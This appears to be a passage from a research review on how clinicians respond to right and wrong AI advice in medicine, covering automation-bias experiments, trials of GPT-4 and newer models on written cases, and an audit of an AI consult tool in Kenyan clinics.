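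The design may exaggerate the harm. The working and faulty software both gave exactly one alert per scenario, but the faulty software gave it for the wrong drug. Students could reasonably have come to expect one problem per patient, so a false alarm may have convinced them that they had already found it. If the faulty software had given no alert, they might have stayed more watchful. On the other hand, each dangerous drug was an unmistakable error with a significant risk or worse, and students who had no software still missed half of them. The participants were also final-year students, not practising doctors, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing.

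### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, practising doctors caught most of the planted errors. The study put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for them, before and after seeing the AI's recommended doses. The AI's doses were unsafe for two of the patients. For one of them, who had infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure, the AI recommended a sharp increase in vasopressor.

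The researchers then asked doctors whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the AI's doses automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior opinion and didn't stop the dose. If letting the dose go ahead counts as accepting the advice, the doctors' d′ (the measure of discrimination described earlier) is about 1.5. Goddard's GPs, who accepted right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate, would have a d′ of about 0.1.

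The doctors probably did so well partly because the errors were extreme. The researchers defined unsafe advice as severe under- or overdosing, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the share of it that doctors stopped. When they tried out the cases on other doctors beforehand, there was 93% agreement about which recommendations were safe, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. This agreement gives the study a solid reference standard even though nobody knows the best dose for the condition, but it also limits the test to errors that most specialists can see. A dose that is moderately too high might do harm for hours, and experts would disagree about whether it was wrong.

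Doctors can also reject an unsafe dose and still move towards it. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, though a study of 38 doctors could easily miss a real difference. Because the unsafe vasopressor doses were further from what doctors had planned, doctors changed their own doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A hospital that only records whether doctors accepted the AI's dose would miss this shift.

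Eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for half of the doctors, recorded 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. But the doctors did not look more at the AI's explanation, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient. That is enough to catch an absurd dose, but a doctor might catch a subtler error only by rechecking the kidney function or the fluid balance.

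In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Doctors kept to their decision 95% of the time, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose then let it go ahead. On a real ward, the pressure might come from a consultant, whose opinion would be harder to resist.

### Flawed advice from a language model

The clearest test with a chatbot concerns diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations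 for three of the six cases.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of an individual error. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so if the groups did equally well on those cases, scores on the other three were about 23 points lower in the group given flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors, and the drop among those who did may have been larger.

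However, the trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may be a benefit that the group given flawed advice missed, rather than harm it suffered. The two treatment experiments that included a no-advice group differ widely on how large that part might be. The benefit of right advice made up about a third of the gap between right and wrong advice in the antidepressant study, and nearly 60% for the dangerous drugs in the prescribing study. The trial shows that physicians' answers depended heavily on whether the advice was sound, but not that they would have done better without ChatGPT.

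### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant wrong advice in these experiments far more often than most AI systems would give dangerous advice. Recommendations were wrong in a third of cases in the antidepressant and intensive care studies, and in half of the cases given to the flawed-advice group in Pakistan. By comparison, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters in Kenyan clinics. These figures are not strictly comparable, because advice can be wrong without being harmful.

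Rarer errors do less total harm, but clinicians may be less alert to them than participants are to frequent planted ones. However, participants in the studies described here may not have become more alert. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, to stop them from forming a view of the AI's accuracy. The physicians who tried the useless drug don't seem to have become suspicious even after 60 meaningless labels.

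Planted errors also don't cluster in the cases clinicians find hard, whereas a real AI's errors tend to. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) left an AI's own errors in place and measured how often doctors made the same mistakes when they didn't see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The AI made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, chosen at random.

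When the AI was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where it was hidden, after adjustment. About 70% of the matches seen with visible suggestions would therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is a plausible estimate of the harm from showing wrong suggestions, but the study was too small to rule out no effect.

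In the same trial, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. This probably overstates the benefit, since the doctors without AI were not allowed to look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. But the result shows how a system can mislead doctors when it is wrong and still help them on balance, which a trial that measures only the effect of planted errors cannot show.

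When the AI is accurate, corrections can outnumber harmful switches by a much wider margin. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw a real AI's answer and then decided again. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's right answer, so at most 13 were harmful switches to a wrong AI answer. The study tested diagnosis from images, which AI often does well. Treatment advice for a complicated patient may be much less accurate, and the ratio of corrections to harmful switches would then be worse.

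Participants in all these experiments also knew that researchers were watching. Some may have been more careful than usual because they suspected a trick, while others may have been less careful because no patient could be hurt. The intensive care doctors considered one patient at a time without time pressure, which probably helped them catch errors. Sánchez concludes that the diagnostic studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is, and that seems right for treatment as well. The conclusion that wrong advice can mislead clinicians is much safer, because the effect appears with labels, alerts, drug recommendations and chatbot text. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* is a review that found 13 studies with separate results for right and wrong advice, and it also reports that wrong advice often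 reduced diagnostic performance.

Drafted messages need separate tests because the clinician has to find the error in a text she is about to send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots clinicians used few AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. This editing gives some protection against sending drafts unread, but a clinician can edit a draft without catching its mistake. Researchers can tell whether she caught it only if they know where the error is.

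### Whether expertise protects

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts and people who are more confident in their own judgement are less likely to follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-imaging decisions and found that a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. That estimate comes from only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

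However, the ear study suggests that part of the experts' advantage comes from a general reluctance to take advice, not better judgement of it. When the AI disagreed with them, professors refused its answer 34% of the time and senior residents 16%. But professors reached the right diagnosis in only 42% of their refusals, compared with 47% for senior residents, though these figures are based on only 26 and 30 refusals. Junior residents refused 20% of the time and were right in 8 of 48 refusals (17%).

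Experts also have less to gain from good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after a right suggestion. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a right diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also right. These errors occurred while experts were using the AI, but they are not automation bias because the suggestion was right.

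On the simulated ward, junior doctors stopped 79% of the unsafe dose recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and seniors in only 28%. Juniors either stopped or asked for a second opinion on 94% of the unsafe recommendations, and seniors did so on 91%. The study suggests that hospitals might let junior doctors use some of these tools only when they can reach a senior colleague. That could be hard to arrange at night, when one consultant is covering several wards.

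Medical experience gave physicians little protection in the experiments with the invented disease. They had practised for more than ten years on average, yet they made the same mistakes that Vinas and colleagues had earlier found among ordinary internet users. The intensive care doctors could compare the AI's dose with their years of treating sepsis, but these physicians had no comparable experience to draw on, and their medical experience did not make them better at working out from results whether a drug worked. Expertise may therefore protect clinicians least when an AI recommends a new drug or a treatment outside their specialty, which is also when they are most likely to ask for advice.

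### Warnings and training

Warning clinicians that the AI makes mistakes left most of the problem in place when Lyell and colleagues tried it. They told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the drug reference, which could be opened directly from the alert. The students still withheld the safe drug after 64% of false alarms. The study had no group that received no warning, so we can't tell whether the warning helped at all.

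Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested the effect of warning people that an AI can make mistakes. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which of two cell colours was more common, a task that needs no medical knowledge. An AI advised them on 60 images and made the same kind of mistake each time it was wrong. Participants then sorted 25 more images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

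In the first experiment, with 175 university students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias than those who read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias participants picked up. A third experiment added a group that worked without AI. This group made fewer errors than people with AI advice, even those who had read the warning.

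The task makes this a hard test for any AI, because people could see the right answer themselves and had little to gain from advice. A clinician choosing between two antidepressants can't see the right answer so easily, so a general warning may reduce her trust in good and bad suggestions alike. In the earlier example of 200 patients, a warning that made the clinician a quarter less likely to accept any suggestion would prevent two or three harmful switches but also about seven corrections.

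Training might do better if it taught clinicians which suggestions to doubt. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether its course made physicians less vulnerable to planted errors, because it had no untrained group. It is often read as evidence that training fails, since all 44 physicians had taken the course and the errors still lowered their scores. A better test would randomise physicians to take the course before or after the experiment and give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. If the trained physicians refused more of the wrong suggestions than the untrained group did, and just as many of the right ones, the course would have taught them to refuse more selectively. If they refused more of both, it would have made them more suspicious of the advice in general.

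## Trials on simulated cases: access to AI, its timing and its explanations

When researchers leave an AI's advice unaltered, they can measure how much clinicians gain from having it. Most such trials use simulated cases, in which graders can mark every plan and no patient is at risk.

### GPT-4 and five difficult cases

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues randomised 92 US physicians to make management decisions on written cases with their usual references alone or with GPT-4 as well. The physicians had an hour for up to five cases, each based on a real patient, and couldn't change an answer once the next part of the case appeared. One patient was a 72-year-old who developed atrial fibrillation after gallbladder removal. Answers to this case could earn up to 23 points for the initial tests, the decision about blood thinners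 and the monitoring after discharge. A strong sample answer earned 21 points and a weak one 8.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual references | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |

The scoring sheets gave points for every answer the expert panel thought reasonable, and few people would list them all, so a score of 43% is not a failing mark.

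Physicians using GPT-4 did not score measurably higher than GPT-4 alone. Without the AI-alone arm, the trial would have looked like evidence for combining physicians with AI. The similar scores don't mean that physicians copied GPT-4's answers, because a physician who drops two of its good ideas and adds two of her own gets the same score as one who pastes in its answer. GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians was uncertain (7.3 points, 95% confidence interval −0.7 to 15.4), partly because the researchers collected only 25 answers from the model.

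Most of the physicians had little practice with language models. Only 24% used one every week, about a fifth had used one once or never, and they received only basic instruction in the trial. More experienced users might have benefited more from GPT-4.

The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, so one reviewer separately rated every response for possible harm, without knowing who had written it. The reviewer judged that severe harm was possible in 7.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 and 7.5% of responses from those without it. A high likelihood of harm was slightly more common with GPT-4 (4.2% versus 2.9%), and a medium likelihood was less common (8.5% versus 11.4%). GPT-4 seems to have helped physicians include more of the right steps without making their plans noticeably safer or more dangerous. This is only a rough check, because it relied on a single reviewer who also helped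 design the trial.

### Stronger models and a penalty for mistakes

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested GPT-5.4 with a scoring method that penalises bad recommendations. Its 100 cases came from electronic consultations, in which a generalist writes to a specialist for advice and the specialist answers from the patient's record. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases by how far benefit outweighed harm.

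The scoring combines two proportions:

precision = appropriate steps proposed / all steps proposed

recall = appropriate steps proposed / all appropriate steps

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of a scoring sheet with ten worthwhile steps, one physician proposed six of them and nothing else. A second physician, who had access to an AI, proposed eight, plus five useless tests and a dangerous drug. If only worthwhile steps count, the second physician leads 8 to 6. On F1, the first leads 0.75 to 0.67. Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to errors that could do more harm, which would put the second physician further behind.

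Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They scored modestly higher with access to AI, but still below leading models working alone. Because the scoring deducted points for inappropriate steps, it is less likely that AI scored well merely by producing long lists.

In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often proposed an appropriate step that the physician then left out of the plan, which may explain some of the physicians' lost marks. When physicians used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case, although longer conversations did not predict better scores. Some physicians with access to the AI didn't use it. Those who did outscored those who didn't by more than the randomised comparison would suggest, but they had chosen to use it and may have been putting more effort into the cases anyway.

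An AI that outscores a generalist can still be unsafe. Depending on the system, the AI's recommendations alone could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing for any patient. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a needed test, so a physician reviewing such a plan needs to look mainly for what is missing.

AI working alone has also outperformed physicians at diagnosis. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Good treatment usually depends on a correct diagnosis, although the diagnosis alone does not determine the treatment.

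### Whose opinion comes first

If the AI is often better than the physician, it matters whether she sees its answer before or after forming her own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. The trial was mainly about diagnosis, but the physicians were also asked for up to three next steps in care for each written case. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and then combine its view with the physician's. GPT-4 then produced a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each proposed diagnosis.

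| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physician-first group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after, so part of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from comparing 27 physicians' answers with the initial answers of 43 others, who may have differed in skill.

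The overall difference between the two orders was 3 points and could easily be due to chance. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect care.

One reason may be that the physician's answer influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the physician went first and pasted in an answer. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer during its own analysis, but it did not always do so.

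This is a problem whenever the AI critiques a clinician's plan. If the clinician types that she intends to give the coughing child amoxicillin, the model may favour amoxicillin because she mentioned it. She could then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's plan from the case alone, storing it, and showing it only after the clinician has written hers.

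In the physician-first group, the AI also failed to show the combined summary in 10% of cases, and a third of the physicians asked it nothing further, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. A better-built system might therefore reduce the AI-first advantage. That advantage also depends on the AI performing well. This one scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, so anything that moved physicians towards its answers was likely to help.

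### When the AI explains itself

Seeing the AI's answer first looks riskier when the AI makes mistakes. Orson Xu of Columbia University led a study of AI explanations, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a written explanation from a language model or images of similar conditions.

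DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong answer without an explanation lowered it by 14.6%. The explanations made right and wrong answers more persuasive, so they did not help laypeople tell them apart.

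Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, according to Columbia DBMI. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which suggests that the protection comes from practice and not just from medical knowledge. But explanations didn't clearly help the physicians either. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could matter in a clinic, because a physician who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test.

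The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when the answer came with a written explanation. Together with Everett's trial, this suggests that showing the AI's answer first increases its influence, whether the answer is right or wrong. A hospital should therefore be more willing to show it first for decisions where the AI is reliably better than its clinicians, such as a generalist's questions about an unfamiliar specialty. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that whether deferring to an AI is appropriate depends on how good its recommendation is.

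Explanations of treatment advice could be more useful than explanations of a skin image, because a clinician can check them. If the AI recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, she can check the latest blood test. If she doesn't, the explanation may only make her more likely to follow the advice, as it did with the laypeople. References in an AI's answer also protect the patient only if somebody reads them.

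### Advice from a specialist or from a machine

To test whether clinicians ignore good suggestions simply because they distrust machines, researchers can vary who the clinicians think the advice came from. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine physicians who teach at medical schools rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought it came from.

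If that holds more widely, removing the AI label or reassuring physicians about the technology would do little to increase their use of good advice. The physicians who passed over GPT-5.4's suggestions might have done the same with a human consultant's. They may have skimmed the answer, forgotten an item, or decided the patient didn't need it.

Specialists may be more sensitive to whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In an earlier experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists rated advice lower when it appeared to come from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice reduced both groups' diagnostic accuracy, whatever its label. A physician can therefore trust human and AI advice equally and still rely on both inappropriately, by being equally uncritical of them.

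### Editing a plan that the AI drafted

In the trials so far, the physician wrote the plan, but in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the AI wrote it and a physician checked it. The system, Google's g-AMIE, used text chat to interview actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It was not supposed to give them any diagnosis or treatment advice. It wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then edited both and decided whether to send the message.

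For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians reviewed their drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

The supervisors' edits improved the AI's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13, and did neither in 43. Their edits improved the diagnoses more often in the human drafts, in 17% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 20% of those from early-career physicians.

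The results for management plans were more mixed. Edits generally made the AI's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better, but the plan overall showed no statistically significant change. Yet the supervisors thought the plan section needed a clinically important edit in half of the scenarios. Either the supervisors were often wrong about what mattered, or the raters had different priorities.

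Some evidence supports the second explanation. The AI's notes were much longer than the human ones, and supervisors often cut them, for example by removing the reasoning behind the diagnosis. A rater looking for completeness could mark down a shortened note, although a busy colleague might prefer it. The supervisors may also have been writing for the patient or for billing, which the raters may not have considered. Vedadi and colleagues add that regression towards the mean could contribute, because most changes to a very good draft can only leave it the same or make it worse.

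Average ratings can also miss the main purpose of a supervisor, which is to catch rare, serious mistakes. In one case, the AI overlooked pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The researchers found that supervisors consistently corrected invented or misremembered details of this kind, but the study's rating scales captured the benefit poorly. A supervisor who makes the wording of ten notes worse but catches one missed emergency could have a poor average score and still be worth employing.

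Supervisors also spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. Independent physicians rated the AI's cases higher in quality than the human-drafted ones, even after review. However, the supervisors had no training in the task and could question the patient only by ordering a follow-up consultation. Google's parent company funded the study, and all but one of the researchers listed a Google affiliation.

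### Does the clinician's review add anything?

These trials support two different conclusions. Clinicians may have little to add once the AI is better than they are, or they may have plenty to add that current ways of working with the AI waste.

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors defended the first view in *JAMA* in August 2026. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their argument. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which humans and AI together outperformed either alone when the human was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one simulated comparison, Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of encounters and primary care physicians in 37%. Emanuel and his colleagues expect AI to work autonomously in some parts of medicine by 2030.

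A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The trials described here fit that pattern. Physicians with GPT-4 matched GPT-4, those in Everett's trial scored slightly below the AI, and those with GPT-5.4 scored below leading models.

Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations, that experts are reluctant to follow algorithms and that experts lose skill as they rely on them. The study of labelled advice casts some doubt on reluctance as an explanation, at least for internists. Loss of skill can hardly explain results from physicians who had barely used a language model.

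Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulated encounters, according to the epocrates summary. Two of the paper's four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that in October the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to portrayals of AI as smarter than physicians, arguing that they diminish physicians' expertise. Physicians also have an interest in the answer, so the studies are a better guide than either side's motives.

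One reason to blame the workflow is that physicians came closer to the AI's score after researchers changed it. An earlier trial gave physicians ordinary GPT-4 for the same cases that Everett and colleagues later used. Those physicians scored a median of 76%, compared with 92% for the model alone. In the later trial, physicians using the redesigned system came within 2 to 5 points of an AI of similar ability. The redesign probably explains some of the improvement, but the later trial also had fewer physicians who were using generative AI for the first time (8%, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

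Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that physicians and AI have different strengths. If the physicians had added the good AI suggestions they left out, their plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or the AI's, so the physicians' plans must have contained something useful that the AI's lacked. But this calculation adds only suggestions that the experts had already marked as appropriate. Like the ideal chooser in the 200-patient example, it shows how large the gain could be, not whether physicians could achieve it without seeing the experts' ratings.

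Evidence from real consultations also suggests that following the AI is not always best. *Comparison of initial artificial intelligence (AI) and final physician recommendations* examined 461 virtual visits. Physician reviewers rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits and the treating physician's better in 11.3%. Always following the AI would therefore have given more patients the better recommendation than always following the physician, but about one patient in nine would have received the worse one.

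Physicians may be better than AI at leaving things out of a care plan. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites a study of real outpatient care in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. Physicians get no credit for this when plans are scored without considering cost and inconvenience.

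In the same paper's small experiment, physicians used AI selectively. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, where their adherence to recommended practice doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. They seem to have relied on the AI more in cases they knew less about. However, physicians may not keep their advantage in restraint. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO chose tests with lower estimated costs than physicians did and was more accurate.

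On written cases, the evidence currently favors the first view. None of these trials has shown physicians with a strong AI clearly beating that AI alone. The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is only a partial exception, because physicians who saw the AI's recommendation did much better than the AI, but its recommendations were poor in most of those cases. Better workflows have brought physicians closer to a strong AI's score, but not yet past it.

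Written cases leave out knowledge of the patient that the AI lacks, one of the main things a clinician can contribute. The clinician and the AI read the same text, so she can improve the plan only by reasoning better about it. Researchers could measure how much such knowledge helps, even with simulated patients, by giving the clinician a fact that the AI doesn't have. The fact would change the right treatment in half of the cases, and the researchers would count how often she overrules the AI when she should and when she shouldn't.

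## Records from working clinics

Clinicians may treat an AI suggestion differently when the patient is real and others are waiting. Clinic records capture those decisions, but most hold only the AI's suggestion and the plan the clinician signed. One exception is a chain of clinics in Kenya that keeps the clinician's notes from before and after the AI's advice.

### Notes before and after the advice

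Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not doctors. In early 2024 Penda added a button called "AI Consult" to its patient record. A clinician who pressed it sent her notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. She could then change her notes or continue without changing them.

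In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. The reviewers attributed a change to the AI only if the change matched something in the AI's response and differed from the initial notes.

Clinicians made no such change in 917 visits (62%), a minor one in 358 and a major one in 194. They changed the treatment plan in 436 (79%) of the 552 changed records.

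The 62% overstates how often clinicians ignored useful advice, because many notes needed no correction. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the initial notes, and about half of those concerns involved an unsuitable medicine. The likely missed corrections are the 362 visits (25% of all visits) in which the AI gave helpful advice about a risk and the clinician went ahead anyway.

Clinicians reduced a risk after the AI's advice in 118 visits, removing it fully in 67 and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes the risk as fully removed in all 118.) One major change involved a child with a cough and abdominal pain. The clinician's first notes contained no bowel diagnosis. The AI pointed out that the child had been soiling for a long time and might be constipated. The clinician re-examined the child, diagnosed encopresis (soiling that often results from constipation), and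 prescribed laxatives, a change of diet and a toilet routine.

In 115 visits, the AI also gave advice that the reviewers considered harmful. That advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of those visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In one case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation and prescribed an antibiotic that the patient should not have had. In another, the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, reached the right diagnosis and referred the patient.

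Checking the AI's responses against local guidelines would have missed most of the harmful ones. The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses fully or mostly followed those guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses must be among them. A long response can follow the guidelines in nearly every line and still recommend one medicine that is wrong for the patient.

Penda's own quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports after the harmful advice and found no patients who had been harmed. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who got worse may have gone to a different clinic.

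### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

The paper's most worrying claim is that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Those rates give a d′ (the signal detection measure described earlier) of about −1, which means clinicians would have done better by reversing every decision to accept or refuse. Goddard's GPs could barely tell right advice from wrong, but even they did not accept wrong advice more often than right advice, so the Kenyan figures need a closer look.

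The 58% is 67 of 115. The 22% matches 118 of 538, which combines 118 visits in which clinicians reduced a risk with 420 in which they continued with a risky plan. But the AI had offered helpful guidance in only 362 of those 420. Only visits with helpful guidance can show whether clinicians followed it, so the better denominator is 118 + 362, or 480. That raises the share of helpful advice that clinicians followed to about 25%.

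The two percentages also measure different outcomes. The reviewers recorded whether the risk to the patient fell when the advice was helpful, and whether the advice appeared in the final notes when it was harmful. A clinician who took a good suggestion in a visit with no safety concern therefore does not count toward the 25%. If only complete successes and complete adoptions count, the rates are 67 of 480 (14%) for helpful advice and 25 of 115 (22%) for harmful advice, which shrinks the gap from 33 percentage points to 8.

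A larger problem is that some of the "harmful advice" was the clinician's own idea. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 responses that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns. Many were matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of them. Most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. If such a mistake appears in the final notes, it shows that the AI and the clinician agreed, but not that the AI influenced the clinician.

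Suppose that *e* of the 115 harmful responses only endorsed or overlooked an existing error, and that all of those errors stayed in the notes. Clinicians then adopted new harmful advice at this rate:

adoption of new harmful advice = (67 − *e*) / (115 − *e*)

| Responses that only endorsed or overlooked an error (*e*) | New harmful advice adopted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 of 115 (58%) |
| 19, just over half of the major concerns | 48 of 96 (50%) |
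| 37, the number of responses that left out a critical diagnosis | 30 of 78 (38%) |
| 51 | 16 of 64 (25%) |

With 51 such responses, clinicians would have followed harmful and helpful advice equally often. Nobody knows the real number, because the re-examination covered only the major concerns, not the 78 minor ones. The true gap is probably much smaller than the published one, but the records don't show whether any gap remains.

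Endorsing a mistake is still a failure, since the clinician asked for a check and got false reassurance. If clinicians too readily adopt bad ideas that the AI introduces, Penda should teach them to doubt it more. But hiding the clinician's plan from the AI at first, as suggested earlier, would help more if the AI mostly endorses errors already in the notes.

Even if the gap is real, it could also come from how much effort each kind of advice takes to follow. Adding a medicine takes one line in the record, while re-examining a reluctant toddler takes time. Nearly half of the harmful responses involved an unsuitable medicine. It would be fairer to compare helpful and harmful advice of the same kind, such as suggestions to add a medicine.

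Clinicians reduced a risk in 118 visits and recorded harmful advice in 67. Even at face value, these counts favour using the AI unless the average harm was more than about 1.8 times as large as the average benefit. If 37 of the 67 cases were errors that the clinician had already made, that threshold rises to about 3.9.

### What the notes leave out

These calculations treat the first set of notes as the clinician's initial plan, but she could press the button before she had finished writing. Suppose she has typed the coughing child's symptoms and her diagnosis, and intends to ask the mother to come back in two days. If the AI suggests the same visit and she then adds it to the notes, the reviewers would attribute the addition to the AI, because it matches the AI's response and was missing from the first notes. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what a clinician planned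 but had not yet written.

The audit also had no comparison group of visits without AI, so it can't separate the AI's effect from that of clinicians taking a second look. In 13 visits, clinicians made changes unrelated to the AI's advice that introduced a new risk. Penda has since run a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in which some clinical officers worked without the AI.

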